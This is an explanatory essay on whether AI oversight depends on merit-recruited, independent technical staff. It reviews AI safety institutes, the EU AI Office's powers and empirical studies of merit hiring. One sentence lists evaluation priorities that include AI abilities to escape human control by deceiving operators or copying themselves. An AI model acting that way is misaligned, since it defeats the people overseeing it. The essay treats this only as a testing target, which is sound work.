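# Does government oversight of AI depend on independent, merit-based technical staffing?

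## What is being claimed about the staffing of AI oversight?

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI systems can do and enforcing rules on the companies that make them. Much of it falls to bodies older than the technology, such as bank supervisors and data protection authorities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that four in five of the governing bodies they mapped have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Since 2023, though, several governments have set up specialist bodies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

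A common argument about these specialist bodies is that a government needs people with rare technical skills to judge a frontier model. On this view, it must choose them for those skills, and they must be able to report bad news without a minister firing them or a company pressuring them.

"General-purpose" has a legal meaning in some places. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies it to models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, instead uses a threshold of 10^26 operations in training. That number is easier to check than "generality", but it will become outdated as frontier models advance. Both laws apply to models rather than products because, as Schwab and colleagues explain, training fixes a model's capabilities and every product built on the model inherits them.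 A bank supervisor who inspects one chatbot sees what it does for the bank's customers, but somebody else has to examine what the underlying model could do for a person planning a cyberattack.

### Institutes and regulators

An AI safety institute runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what safeguards can stop it from doing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four early priorities for evaluations at the first such institute: help that a system could give malicious users (in cybercrime or biology, for instance), harms to society, how well a system's safeguards hold, and abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The paper also said that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

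That body is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and it still tests models that companies submit voluntarily. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), it cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release, and the companies can stop cooperating at any time.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) goes through its powers article by article. Article 91 of the Act lets the Office demand documents from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code. Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.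 Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; for Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission reserves them for cases that technical talks with a developer do not settle.

Suppose testers in London and Brussels both find that a new model gives usable help with a biological weapon. UK AISI can tell the company and ministers what it found, and publish it. The EU's AI Office can order the company to fix the problem. If the company refuses, the office can fine it or take the model off the European market.

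Most governments have chosen something closer to the British model. Schwab and colleagues looked only at twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes China and the United States, though the United States has its own testing center. Eleven of the twenty have an evaluation body, and only the European one can act on what it finds. They call this a gap in authority, not in capability. The distinction matters for staffing because better staff would help an institute notice more but would not give it the power to stop anything.

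### Four claims in one

The argument about staff has stronger and weaker versions. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about police use of general-purpose AI, proposes an oversight body with concentrated technical expertise, regulatory authority, and independence from vendors, police forces and the government itself. It calls each of these features "necessary". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the less specific claim that enforcement of the AI Act "ultimately depends on the institutional capacity" of the authorities in charge. Such claims can combine at least four things that a government can have or lack separately.

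**Merit recruitment** means choosing officials for their skills and qualifications instead of their political or personal connections. Its opposite is patronage, in which those in power give public jobs to their supporters or associates. *When the Victor Cannot Claim the Spoils* describes a patronage state as one where political and personal criteria largely determine who enters the bureaucracy and how their careers progress.

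Merit-based hiring does not guarantee technical expertise. A ministry could select officials through a fair examination in constitutional law and still have nobody who can test an AI model. Fukuyama (2013) makes the general point in *What Is Governance?* that selecting officials on merit neither defines merit nor ensures that their skills keep up with changing technology.

People can also confuse hiring on merit with merely avoiding patronage. *Bureaucratic Selection and Weberian Values* (2026) compared Indonesian officials who owed their jobs to the merit system, to a lottery or to patronage. The tasks measured their commitment to "Weberian" values, named after Max Weber, the sociologist who gave the classic description of modern bureaucracy. Merit recruits and lottery winners did about equally well, and both groups did better than the patronage recruits. So some of the benefit people credit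 to examinations may come from preventing politicians from choosing officials. But the tasks did not measure engineering skill, and a lottery open to everyone is unlikely to find people who can test a frontier model.

**Tenure protection** consists of rules that stop politicians from dismissing officials for political reasons. Tenure protection and merit recruitment can each exist without the other. A minister's relative hired through connections may have a job for life, and an engineer hired on merit may work on a contract that the minister can end at any time. Researchers therefore study the two separately. Oliveros and Schuster did so in a survey experiment with public servants in the Dominican Republic (*Merit, Tenure, and Bureaucratic Behavior*), and Meyer-Sahling, Mikkelsen and Schuster did so with 7,300 public servants in five countries (*Merit Recruitment, Tenure Protections and Public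 Service Motivation*). Weber's account of bureaucracy gives little support to tenure protection, because his ideal officials work under strict discipline and control, which Fukuyama thinks incompatible with civil service protection.

**Independence** needs the most explanation. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, define an agency's political independence as the degree to which it makes day-to-day decisions without politicians interfering, through inducements or threats, and without considering political preferences. Formal independence is the degree of independence that the agency's legal instruments provide. Hanretty and Koop measure it by asking a list of questions about the statute. Does the head serve a fixed term, and for how long? Can the government dismiss the head and, if so, only for reasons unrelated to policy? Who controls the budget and personnel policy?

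Actual independence, meaning independence in practice, is much harder to observe. Hanretty and Koop infer it from the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 Western European agencies. They combine two signs of weak independence: how often a new chief executive arrives within six months of a change of government, and how quickly chief executives turn over in general. Both are rough. Low turnover could mean that politicians leave the agency alone, or that its head avoids conflict with them. Still, the measure can detect pressure that a reading of the statute would miss. Portugal's government, for example, declined to reappoint Abel Mateus as chairman of its competition authority after he had quarrelled with ministers over antitrust action against former state-owned utilities. It could do this legally by letting his term expire.

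Independence from the companies is separate from independence from politicians, and the two may even conflict. Hanretty and Koop cite an earlier suggestion that an agency may gain some freedom from politicians by relying on the firms it regulates. An institute that needs companies to hand over their models voluntarily has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with them, however independent it is of ministers.

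Formally, neither of the European bodies is far from politics. UK AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government, and was created by a ministerial decision, not a statute. The AI Office is part of the Commission. Most comparisons of AI policy also cover formal arrangements like these. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) says that its framework assesses what official documents provide and does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

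The last part of the claim is that an oversight body needs enough **technical specialists** to do the work. Fukuyama counts the education and professionalism of officials as a critical measure of what a state can do. He credits professional staffing with part of the improvement in developing countries' central banks since the debt crises of the 1980s. Without specialists, officials who are honest, secure and free from interference may still have to take the developer's word for what the model does.

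### Capacity and autonomy

Fukuyama defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services. He suggests judging the executive branch by its capacity and autonomy. Capacity consists of resources and the professionalism of the staff. An agency has more autonomy when politicians give it fewer and more general instructions.

Fukuyama argues that more capacity is always better, but that the quality of government rises and then falls as autonomy increases. With too little autonomy, politicians dictate every detail or fill the agency with their own appointees, leaving officials no room for judgment. With too much, officials choose their own goals. His examples of the latter are the military services of imperial Germany and Japan, highly competent organizations that took over foreign policy from the politicians before the two world wars.

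The peak of the curve, which marks the best level of autonomy, moves to the right as an agency's capacity rises. If incompetent and self-dealing appointees fill an agency, it makes sense to bind them with clear rules, so the best level of autonomy is low. If trained professionals fill it, detailed rules mostly get in their way. Professionals also need more autonomy because outsiders find their work hard to judge and have to rely a good deal on the norms professionals absorbed in training. On a chart with autonomy along the bottom and capacity up the side, the best combinations form a line that climbs from lower left to upper right.

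Suppose an AI testing institute has sixty excellent researchers, but its minister picks the models they examine, edits their reports and decides which ones to publish. It belongs in the upper left of the chart, and the remedy is to reduce the minister's control. Now suppose an AI commission has a secure budget, a director whom nobody can dismiss and wide discretion over what to investigate, but no staff who can run an evaluation. It belongs in the lower right. More independence would make this commission worse, because it would have more freedom to act on judgments it is not equipped to make. It needs specialists, but Fukuyama thinks capacity cannot rise much in a short time, so the advice for the meantime is tighter rules.

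The four claims do not map exactly onto the chart's two axes, capacity and autonomy. Specialists clearly belong under capacity. Patronage reduces both, since it brings in weaker staff and gives politicians control over recruitment. Autonomy also differs slightly from what Hanretty and Koop mean by political independence, because a regulator whose statute prescribes every step has little autonomy even if politicians never interfere. Neither axis covers the kind of legal powers that distinguish the AI Office from UK AISI.

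Fukuyama's framework is also a proposal, not a finding. He placed countries on the chart by judgment and said that the data to do better did not exist for most of them. Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013) reports that scholars who responded to him often complained that he concentrates on governments and ignores governance by private actors. The complaint has some merit for AI. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues collected, 90 provide for self-assessment, which means much of the testing depends on the skill and candor of people outside government.

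### Three meanings of "depends on"

The claim that oversight depends on independent, expert staff could mean that such staff are necessary, that they are sufficient, or that they help on average. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

A necessary cause must be present whenever its effect is (*Models of Causality and Causal Inference*, 2022), so if tenure protection is necessary, every body that oversees AI well has it. Testing the claim therefore means examining successful bodies. A single effective institute whose staff the minister could dismiss at will would refute it. People usually cite agencies that lost their protections and then failed, but such cases fit both this claim and the weaker one that protection helps but isn't necessary.

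If tenure protection is sufficient, every body that has it performs well. Testing this claim means examining the bodies that have tenure protection, and a single failure among them is enough to disprove it. Hardly anyone would argue that a single feature is sufficient, but governments imply something like it whenever they present a new statute or a hiring drive as the solution.

The claim about averages is more modest and takes more data to test. Mahoney and Goertz (2006), in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, describe it as the difference between the mean outcome for cases with the feature and the mean for cases without it. Exceptions do not refute an average, but the comparison can mislead if the groups differ in other ways. A rich and stable country, for example, may well hire on merit and regulate competently for largely unrelated reasons. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, where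 an outside event, such as a reform that reaches some offices before others, separates cause from correlation.

Whether agencies' independence in practice depends on their formal independence varies with what "depends on" means. Maggetti (2007) compared 16 Western European agencies and concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Hanretty and Koop looked at averages over a larger set and found that formal independence was an important determinant of independence in practice, along with the rule of law and the number of political actors whose consent a government needs. Both findings can be right, because legal protections can make political interference less likely on average even though some agencies avoid it without them and others get no benefit from them.

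A cause can also work only in combination with others. Mahoney and Goertz discuss factors that are neither necessary nor sufficient alone but are an indispensable part of a combination that is sufficient. Fukuyama's view of autonomy is similar, since he expects it to help skilled agencies and harm unskilled ones. If he is right, a study that pools the two kinds of agency could miss two large, opposite effects because they average out to near zero.

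All of these tests require some way to recognize good oversight, which is difficult. Fukuyama warns against judging the quality of a state by its results, because results also depend on the society it governs. A year without an AI disaster might reflect a capable overseer, careful developers or luck.

The specialist bodies for frontier AI date from 2023 or later and are far too few and too new to give a reliable average, so evidence about averages has to come from older agencies in other fields. The claim that independent, merit-based technical staffing is necessary has a different problem. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* concedes that no jurisdiction yet has a body with all the features it calls for. It argues for them by reasoning about incentives and scarce skills. That reasoning may be sound, but nobody can yet check it against a body that has all the features,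 or against one that succeeded without them.

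## Do countries that recruit officials on merit regulate better?

Researchers have compared the bureaucracies of whole countries since the 1990s. They usually ask experts how a country recruits its officials, then check whether countries that recruit on merit have faster growth, better regulation or less corruption. On average they do, but it is much less clear how far merit recruitment is the cause. None of these researchers measured whether officials notice dangers that a company has missed or concealed, which is the outcome that matters most for AI oversight.

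### Economic growth

The first comparisons studied economic growth rather than regulation. In *Bureaucracy and Growth* (1999), Evans and Rauch tested Weber's claim that capitalist economies grow faster when bureaucracies recruit on merit and offer predictable careers. No suitable data existed, so between 1993 and 1996 they collected answers from 126 experts on 35 developing countries. Each expert named the four agencies with the most power over a country's economic policy and answered questions about them.

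Evans and Rauch asked for facts about each country's officials, such as what share of senior officials had entered by examination, how many years a typical official stayed, and how salaries compared with those of private managers. They did not ask for ratings of how good the agencies were, which commercial firms already sold, because a rater who knows that a country has grown fast will tend to give its officials high marks. They combined ten items into a "Weberianness" scale, on which Kenya scored 1 and Singapore 13.5.

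Only two of the ten items concern examinations. Most of the others concern careers, pay and prestige, and a country scored lower if its officials moved back and forth between government and business. An AI institute that hired engineers from industry on short contracts would score poorly on those items, however carefully it selected the engineers.

The scale had a correlation of 0.67 with growth in income per person between 1970 and 1990, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its correlation with income at the start of the period was only 0.05, so high scorers did not tend to start out richer. After Evans and Rauch adjusted for initial income and schooling, each extra point on the scale went with about 16 percentage points more growth over the twenty years. South Korea scored 13 and the Philippines 6, so the predicted gap in their growth is about 112 percentage points.

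Much of this rests on Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which combined very fast growth with very Weberian agencies. When Evans and Rauch added a variable that marks out these four, the scale's coefficient fell from 0.615 to 0.247. (The coefficient is the expected change in growth, in standard deviations, when the scale rises by one standard deviation.) When they also marked out Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa, the relationship was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. Thirty-five countries are too few to tell whether East Asia grew for other reasons and happened to have Weberian agencies, or grew in large part because of them. If the agencies were a large part of the reason, the extra variable removes the effect that Evans and Rauch were looking for.

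Some countries were clear exceptions. Portugal and Peru both scored 5, but Portugal grew much faster than its initial income and schooling would predict, and Peru grew much more slowly.

Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell (2020) retested the idea on far longer data in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, which shares its main title with the older article. They used expert ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project on political institutions, with some series going back to 1789. The long series let them control for each country's lasting characteristics, such as geography and colonial history, by comparing the country with its own past. Comparing South Korea with Peru, for example, would mix in the effects of everything else that differs between them. Because bureaucracies change slowly, this method needs many decades of data to capture enough change.

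Cornell and colleagues concluded that earlier comparisons between countries had "vastly overstated" the relationship. Their own estimates were mostly positive but modest, and most were not statistically significant. They think any effect may operate in the short term and be stronger in recent decades. They suggest this could be because production technologies have become more complex, making the bureaucracy matter more. If that is right, merit recruitment may do more good for a technology like AI than the historical average implies. But this explanation is a conjecture, and they note that the same pattern could appear because bureaucracies of the distant past are harder to measure.

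### Regulatory quality

Growth depends on much besides regulation. Nistotskaya and Cingolani (2015) examined regulation directly in *Bureaucratic Structure, Regulatory Quality, and Entrepreneurship in a Comparative Perspective*. They expected a connection for two reasons. Merit recruitment may bring in more competent officials, who write and apply better rules. It may also reassure investors, because an official who does not owe the job to a politician has less reason to favor that politician's friends.

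Nistotskaya and Cingolani measure merit using a survey by the Quality of Government Institute at the University of Gothenburg. In three waves between 2008 and 2011, 1,053 experts, most of them academics, rated 135 countries. They rated how often, in public sector recruitment, "the skills and merits of the applicants decide who gets the job", from 1 ("hardly ever") to 7 ("almost always"), following instructions to judge actual practice rather than the law. A country's merit score is the average of its experts' answers. Nistotskaya and Cingolani kept only the 107 countries with at least three experts.

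They measured regulatory quality with a World Bank index that compiles perceptions of a government's ability to make and carry out sound policies that permit and promote private-sector development. They also used the World Bank's Doing Business ranking of 189 countries, which put those with the easiest conditions for local firms at the top.

Countries with higher merit scores did better on both measures. To see how much of this pattern other differences between countries could explain, Nistotskaya and Cingolani ran the comparison three times, adding controls each time. The first controlled for economic complexity, meaning how varied a country's products are, because a complex economy may create demand for better rules. The second added checks on the executive, a British legal tradition and the size of government. The third added income per person in 1970 and recent growth. The coefficients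 below give the expected difference for each extra point of merit.

| Controls | Countries in the two comparisons | Regulatory quality index | Places in the Doing Business ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic complexity | 87 and 89 | 0.33 | 14.9 |
| Also checks on the executive, legal tradition, size of government | 85 and 86 | 0.30 | 10.9 |
| Also income in 1970, recent growth | 61 and 62 | 0.23 | 7.5 |

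For a country with a merit score of 3 and an economic complexity score of zero, the simplest equation predicts a regulatory quality of −1.20 + (0.33 × 3), or −0.21. If the merit score were 5, the prediction would be −1.20 + (0.33 × 5), or 0.45. A two-point difference in merit is therefore associated with a difference of 0.66 in regulatory quality, on an index that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5 and has a standard deviation of roughly 1.

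With all the controls, the same two-point difference goes with a difference of 0.46, which is roughly the gap between a country in the middle of the world ranking and one about a third of the way down from the top. The margin of error is wide, since the data are compatible with anything from about 0.26 to 0.66. The equation compares different countries at about the same time, and no country in the data moved two points, so the result is not a forecast of what happens when a government reforms its hiring.

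The coefficient fell from 0.33 to 0.23 when controls were added, but 26 countries also dropped out for lack of data, so some of the decline may reflect the change in sample rather than the controls. The missing data are probably mainly income figures for 1970, since many of today's states, such as the former Soviet republics, did not exist then. Still, the coefficient stayed well above zero throughout, with a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06.

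The Doing Business result is weaker. With all controls included, countries that score two points higher on merit rank about 15 places better. That is half the gap in the simplest comparison, and it is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

The experts' ratings of "skills and merits" correlated at −0.84 with their ratings, in the same survey, of how much politics influences hiring. A high merit score therefore largely means that politicians do not hand out jobs. The comparison can't show whether actively selecting for skill adds much beyond keeping politics out of hiring.

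### Protection from dismissal

The survey had no item on tenure protection, and nobody had collected merit scores for long enough to track countries over time. Nistotskaya and Cingolani therefore used records of whether central bank governors served out their fixed terms. Early departures are mostly political, so the researchers took them as a sign of weak tenure protection across the core bureaucracy. They call this assumption "rather strong", but argue that a government willing to remove a prominent central banker is unlikely to spare lesser-known officials.

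The index is the number of governors who left on schedule over the previous twenty years minus the number who left early, all divided by the total number of departures plus one. If five governors left a central bank in that time, four of them on schedule, the index is (4 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.5. If all five had left on schedule, it would be 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

Nistotskaya and Cingolani then compared each country with itself between 1990 and 2010. Tenure protection alone had a coefficient of 0.05 and was not significant. When they added the size of government as a control, the coefficient rose to 0.22 and became strongly significant, and it stayed there as they added checks on the executive, income, growth and changes in the ruling party's ideology. They conclude that the data "lend strong support" to a causal link.

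The paper's conclusion seems too confident. The paper attributes the jump in the estimate for tenure protection to a strong association between tenure protection and the size of government. But government size had an estimated effect of about zero on regulatory quality, so controlling for it should not change another estimate much. The sample also shrank at the same step, from 1,306 yearly observations in 116 countries to 801 in 98, and this looks like the likelier cause. If so, the result depends on which countries happened to have data on government size.

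The effect is also small, even at face value. In the example above, one fewer early departure in twenty years raises the index by 0.33, which is associated with a gain of 0.07 in regulatory quality. A country that went from removing all five governors early to removing none would gain about 0.37, less than the difference associated with two points of merit. The index also covers only the people at the top of an agency, so it doesn't measure whether a lower-level engineer can report an unwelcome test result and keep the job.

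### Competence or impartiality?

Merit recruitment could improve regulation by making officials more competent or more impartial. In *On mechanisms of meritocratic recruitment*, Kolvani and Nistotskaya (2025) tried to separate these two effects using almost 1,500 yearly observations from 137 countries between 2006 and 2019. Their outcome measure was the number of newly registered companies per 1,000 adults.

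Their method, mediation analysis, splits a relationship into the paths it might take. It uses three equations, shown here without their constants and control variables:

- competence = a₁ × merit + error
- impartiality = a₂ × merit + error
- new companies = c × merit + b₁ × competence + b₂ × impartiality + error

The competence path is a₁ × b₁. For example, if one more unit of merit went with 0.5 more units of competence, and one more unit of competence went with a score 0.4 higher on the scale for new companies, the path would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The impartiality path is a₂ × b₂, and c covers any other effect merit might have.

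In the main analysis, the paths through competence and impartiality were both positive and significant, while the direct effect of merit recruitment, c, did not differ clearly from zero. Kolvani and Nistotskaya take this to suggest that merit recruitment works mainly through those two paths, though they add that other paths might cancel one another out. With all controls included, merit recruitment's total effect was significant only at the 10 percent level.

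The competence path held up less well when they varied the analysis. They reran it with ratings from public administration specialists, because V-Dem's raters are experts on democracy and may assume that democratic governments are also impartial. The competence path then lost significance, while the impartiality path was barely significant at the 10 percent level. The competence path also lost significance when they controlled for education and urban population.

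Kolvani and Nistotskaya attribute the discrepancy in the specialists' data to the small sample, 163 observations from two points in time. They may be right, but the discrepancy could also come from their measure of competence, which is the number of procedures, the time and the cost involved in registering a company. A skilled civil service may reduce all three, but so may a simpler company law, whatever the quality of the officials. A country with many well-educated people will also probably have capable officials under almost any hiring system, so a control for education can absorb part of the effect that the competence path should capture.

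The impartiality path may look stronger than it is. In the main analysis both merit and impartiality are V-Dem ratings, and in the rerun both come from the same survey of specialists. An expert with a good general impression of a country's officials is likely to rate them highly on both. The competence indicator comes from the World Bank, so its link with merit isn't inflated in this way.

Kolvani and Nistotskaya acknowledge further limits. The mediation method cannot fully use data that follow countries over time. The sample includes only 58 percent of low-income countries. Merit recruitment and tenure protection are also closely correlated (0.73 in a 2021 survey of experts), so a benefit that researchers credit to merit recruitment may partly come from how hard it is to fire officials.

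The study is stronger evidence that merit recruitment protects officials from improper influence than that it makes them more capable, but the case for specialist AI testers depends heavily on their capability.

### Corruption and the wider literature

The most consistent results concern corruption. Dahlstrom, Lapuente and Teorell (2012), in *The Merit of Meritocratization*, compared 52 countries and found less corruption where officials got their jobs on merit, after controlling for many political and economic factors. Competitive salaries, career stability and internal promotion made no significant difference, and neither did formal entrance examinations once the analysis accounted for whether skills decided who got the job.

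Their explanation is that merit recruits have different careers from political appointees, and it holds even if they are no cleverer or more honest. A politician who wants to steer a contract to a friend needs officials to cooperate, or at least to keep quiet. An appointee whose career depends on the politician has a strong reason to do so, while a career official has little to gain and may be ruined if the scheme comes out. By the same logic, Dahlstrom and colleagues warn that a bureaucracy made up only of merit recruits, with no outsiders to check it, could also become corrupt.

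The finding that better-paid officials were not noticeably less corrupt does not show whether a government can recruit machine-learning engineers on ordinary civil service pay.

In a broader review, *What does the evidence tell us about merit principles and government performance?*, Oliveira, Abner and colleagues (2023) selected 96 empirical articles from 1,090 search records dated 1990 to 2022 and suggestions from three other scholars. Merit recruitment appears in 22 of these articles, or 24 if studies of competitive examinations are included. All five articles that related merit recruitment to corruption linked it to less corruption. Three articles linked it to better government performance, and two linked it to more whistleblowing, which matters if AI testers are to report what they find.

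The review covers three decades of research, but only one of its articles on merit recruitment examined regulatory quality. That article is presumably Nistotskaya and Cingolani's, which the review discusses at some length. The review therefore adds almost nothing to that study's evidence on whether merit recruitment improves regulation.

The evidence on job security is thinner and more mixed. Oliveira and colleagues found 11 articles on it. Some linked it to better services, stronger motivation or better-performing work units. But three of the four articles on corruption found no effect, and one found that officials with more job security had less motivation to serve the public.

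The review concludes that merit recruitment, tenure protection, impartiality and professionalism are "strongly associated" with better performance and less corruption. The association may not be causal, since nearly half of the articles (48 percent) compare people, organizations or countries at one point in time, and only 5 percent are experiments. Oliveira and colleagues gave every method equal weight, so the review in effect counts findings, and ten studies with the same flaw would count for more than one good experiment. They also included only English-language articles in peer-reviewed journals, which may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

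### From whole countries to an AI institute

One reason for caution in applying these findings to AI oversight is that nearly all of the numbers are people's impressions. The main result on regulatory quality links experts' judgments of how officials get their jobs to a World Bank index of perceptions of how well the government regulates. If people think of Denmark as well run, they may rate it highly on everything, and the two measures would then correlate even if recruitment made no difference. Random disagreement among experts, by contrast, makes any real relationship look weaker. The Doing Business ranking is less affected by shared impressions because it relies more on counts of procedures, days and costs, but it also had the weakest link with merit.

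Causation could run backward as well. Good regulation may help to make a country rich and stable, which makes it easier to afford merit recruitment. Controlling for income in 1970 partly addresses this problem. But the experts rated merit between 2008 and 2011, and the regulatory quality figures are for 2010 and 2011, so the data do not show which came first. Nistotskaya and Cingolani acknowledge that reverse causation remains possible, and that a factor they left out could drive both merit recruitment and regulatory quality. Dahlstrom and colleagues found that the link between merit recruitment and corruption held when they controlled for how corrupt each country had been in 1996. Studies of reforms within a single country are better suited to testing whether merit recruitment improves regulation.

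Even if merit recruitment improves regulation across whole countries, the same may not hold for an AI institute with a few hundred staff or fewer. Nistotskaya and Cingolani's experts rated a statement about the entire public sector, including schoolteachers and local clerks. A country could hire nearly all of these people fairly and still fill its AI institute with a minister's friends, or do the reverse. Evans and Rauch suggest that Weberian structures in the "strategic core" of a bureaucracy may be sufficient, since their data covered only the main economic agencies. That would be encouraging for AI oversight, because a government can reform one office much faster than a whole civil service. But those agencies had the power to make economic policy, and most AI institutes can only advise.

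The countries in these studies also range from patronage to merit, while governments with specialist AI bodies tend to be nearer the merit end. On the index of professional bureaucracy that Dahlstrom, Lapuente and Teorell built for their 52 countries, the United Kingdom came eighth and the United States twentieth. Using a single coefficient means assuming that moving from 5 to 6 on the merit scale does as much good as moving from 2 to 3, which may not be true. If most of the benefit comes from keeping patronage out, as the Indonesian comparison with lottery winners tentatively suggested, governments that have already done so can expect to gain little by refining their hiring rules further, though they could lose a lot by moving back toward patronage.

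The most serious problem is the choice of outcomes. The regulatory quality index gives higher scores for policies that promote private business, the Doing Business ranking places countries higher when firms face low barriers, and Kolvani and Nistotskaya counted new companies. But part of an AI regulator's job is to constrain companies. If one regulator cleared every model in a week, and another took two months and found a dangerous flaw in one model out of twenty, an index of delays and procedures would score the first regulator higher.

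The correlation between merit recruitment and business-friendly rules is not evidence that merit recruits are better or worse at detecting danger. The abilities that help an official draft a clear rule on company registration may well help with a technical investigation too, but these findings don't test that. The findings on corruption are more relevant, since an inspector who takes bribes will overlook a hazard on purpose. But an honest inspector can also miss a hazard because they lack the skill to recognize it, and none of these data sets would distinguish the two cases.

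## Does merit hiring cause better government performance?

Countries that recruit on merit differ from other countries in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of merit recruitment. A proper experiment would randomly assign half of a group of similar government offices to hire on merit, then compare the results some years later. The assignment should be random because, if offices could choose, the most motivated managers might adopt examinations first, and their offices might do better because of the managers. Governments rarely agree to such experiments, so researchers look for natural experiments instead.

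The most useful natural experiment comes from the United States. For much of the nineteenth century, American parties gave federal jobs to their supporters, took part of their salaries, and often replaced them after elections. In 1881 a man who had been denied a federal job shot President James Garfield, and two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which required open, competitive examinations for some federal jobs. Among post offices and customs houses, the act at first covered only those with at least 50 employees, so size rather than managers' wishes determined which ones had to change. Two pairs of economists have used this rule and reached different results.

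### One law, two results

*Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) studies post offices. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) studies the Customs Service, which then collected more than half of federal revenue. Both papers compare the change in reformed offices with the change in unreformed offices over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences.

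As a hypothetical example, if yearly errors fell from 1,000 to 700 in the reformed offices and from 200 to 175 in the others, errors would be at 70 percent of their earlier level in the reformed offices and 87.5 percent in the others. Since 0.70 ÷ 0.875 is 0.80, the estimated effect of the reform would be a 20 percent reduction. The reformed offices can be much larger than the others without biasing this estimate, as long as both groups would have followed the same trend without the reform. Nobody can prove that they would have, but in both studies the two groups moved roughly in parallel before the reform.

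| | Post offices | Customs districts |
|---|---|---|
| Offices reformed | 23 large cities in 1883, 30 more as they grew, 556 in 1893 | 11 districts in 1883 |
| Jobs covered | All clerks and letter carriers | Most jobs paying $900 a year or more |
| Comparison group | Cities not yet reformed, from 2,319 in the data | Districts with 10 to 49 employees |
| New recruits | No clear change | In exam posts, 9 percentage points more likely to have had a professional occupation |
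| Staff leaving | 4.5 to 5 points lower per year (average 18 percent) | 12.6 points lower over two years (47 percent in the comparison group) |
| Performance | 15 to 20 percent fewer delivery errors | No significant change in revenue per dollar spent |

The postal result rests on an unusually good measure of performance. Clerks of the Railway Mail Service, a separate branch, recorded the mail that each city's office had misdirected, so offices could not underreport their own errors. Errors fell by 20 percent in the simplest comparison and by about 15 percent after controlling for office size. They followed much the same path after 1883 and after 1893, which makes it less likely that some other event of the 1880s explains the improvement. In a group of larger cities with free home delivery, carriers in reformed offices also handled 8 to 10 percent more mail each, and the cost per item fell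 by 10 to 12 percent.

According to the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Aneja and Xu's data suggested that better recruits did not explain these gains, although the researchers had at first thought they might. The examinations applied only to newcomers, and five years after the reform, half the staff of the average reformed office still owed their jobs to patronage. The new recruits were also similar to the old ones in age, literacy and origin.

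The reform did change how long people stayed. Before it, many clerks and carriers left around presidential elections. Afterward fewer did, and patronage appointees benefited as much as people who had passed an examination. Average service in the data was only 1.4 years, and the reform added 0.6 to 0.7 years. Errors also fell most in election years, when an unreformed office would have been training new staff.

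Aneja and Xu conclude that the reform worked mainly by keeping experienced people in their jobs. They acknowledge that their evidence on recruits is thin. They could find only 36 percent of the staff in the census, and literacy is a crude measure of how quickly and accurately somebody can sort mail. Better selection may have helped a little without showing up in the data, but it would not explain why the gains were concentrated in election years.

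In the customs houses, selection clearly improved. Fewer than one in ten new employees had previously worked in a profession such as law or accounting, and in the posts that required an examination this share rose by 9 percentage points, roughly doubling. The examinations tested practical skills, such as bookkeeping for clerks and measurement for gaugers. Staff also stayed longer, and by 1893 nearly 60 percent of the workforce in the reformed districts had entered by examination. Yet these districts did not collect significantly more revenue or spend significantly less, even when the data were extended to twenty years after the reform.

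### Why the customs houses did not improve

Moreira and Pérez put much of the blame on the jobs the law left out. Positions paying less than $900 a year required no examination, so anyone who still wanted to hand out jobs had a reason to create more of these positions. The share of staff in exempt positions rose by 18 percentage points, from under 15 percent before the reform. The reformed districts ended up with 62 percent more people in exempt positions and about 20 percent fewer in posts that required an examination, such as clerk, examiner and inspector, though the second figure could be due to chance. In Burlington, Vermont, the number of posts subject to examination fell from 21 to 3 within a few years. The Civil Service Commission, which ran the examinations, complained that customs houses could exempt a job from examination by lowering its salary or changing its title.

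The law also didn't cover the collectors, who headed the districts and hired and fired everyone else. They remained political appointees. To find out whether it mattered who held the post, Moreira and Pérez looked at 33 collectors who died in office, since a death is unlikely to be a response to a district's results. Spending changed more around these deaths than it normally did from year to year. So did revenue per dollar spent, but that result is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the abstract of the published 2024 article, Moreira and Pérez describe the reform's incomplete reach as "key" to its partial success and suggest that leaving the choice of collectors to politicians may have been a missed opportunity.

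The act covered every clerk and carrier in a reformed post office, so post offices had no such loophole. This is one of three plausible reasons for the different results.

One difference is the outcome each study measured. A misrouted letter is usually the fault of the person who sorted it, while customs revenue depends heavily on how much Americans import. Customs officers could have become faster or applied the tariff more accurately without collecting more money, and Moreira and Pérez had no data on speed or accuracy.

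The other is statistical. With only eleven reformed districts, the customs estimates are imprecise. They rule out a revenue increase of more than 21 percent, but not one of 10 or 15 percent. Aneja and Xu point out that their own estimate falls within the range the customs study allows. So the customs study found no proof of improvement, a weaker result than finding that merit recruitment made no difference.

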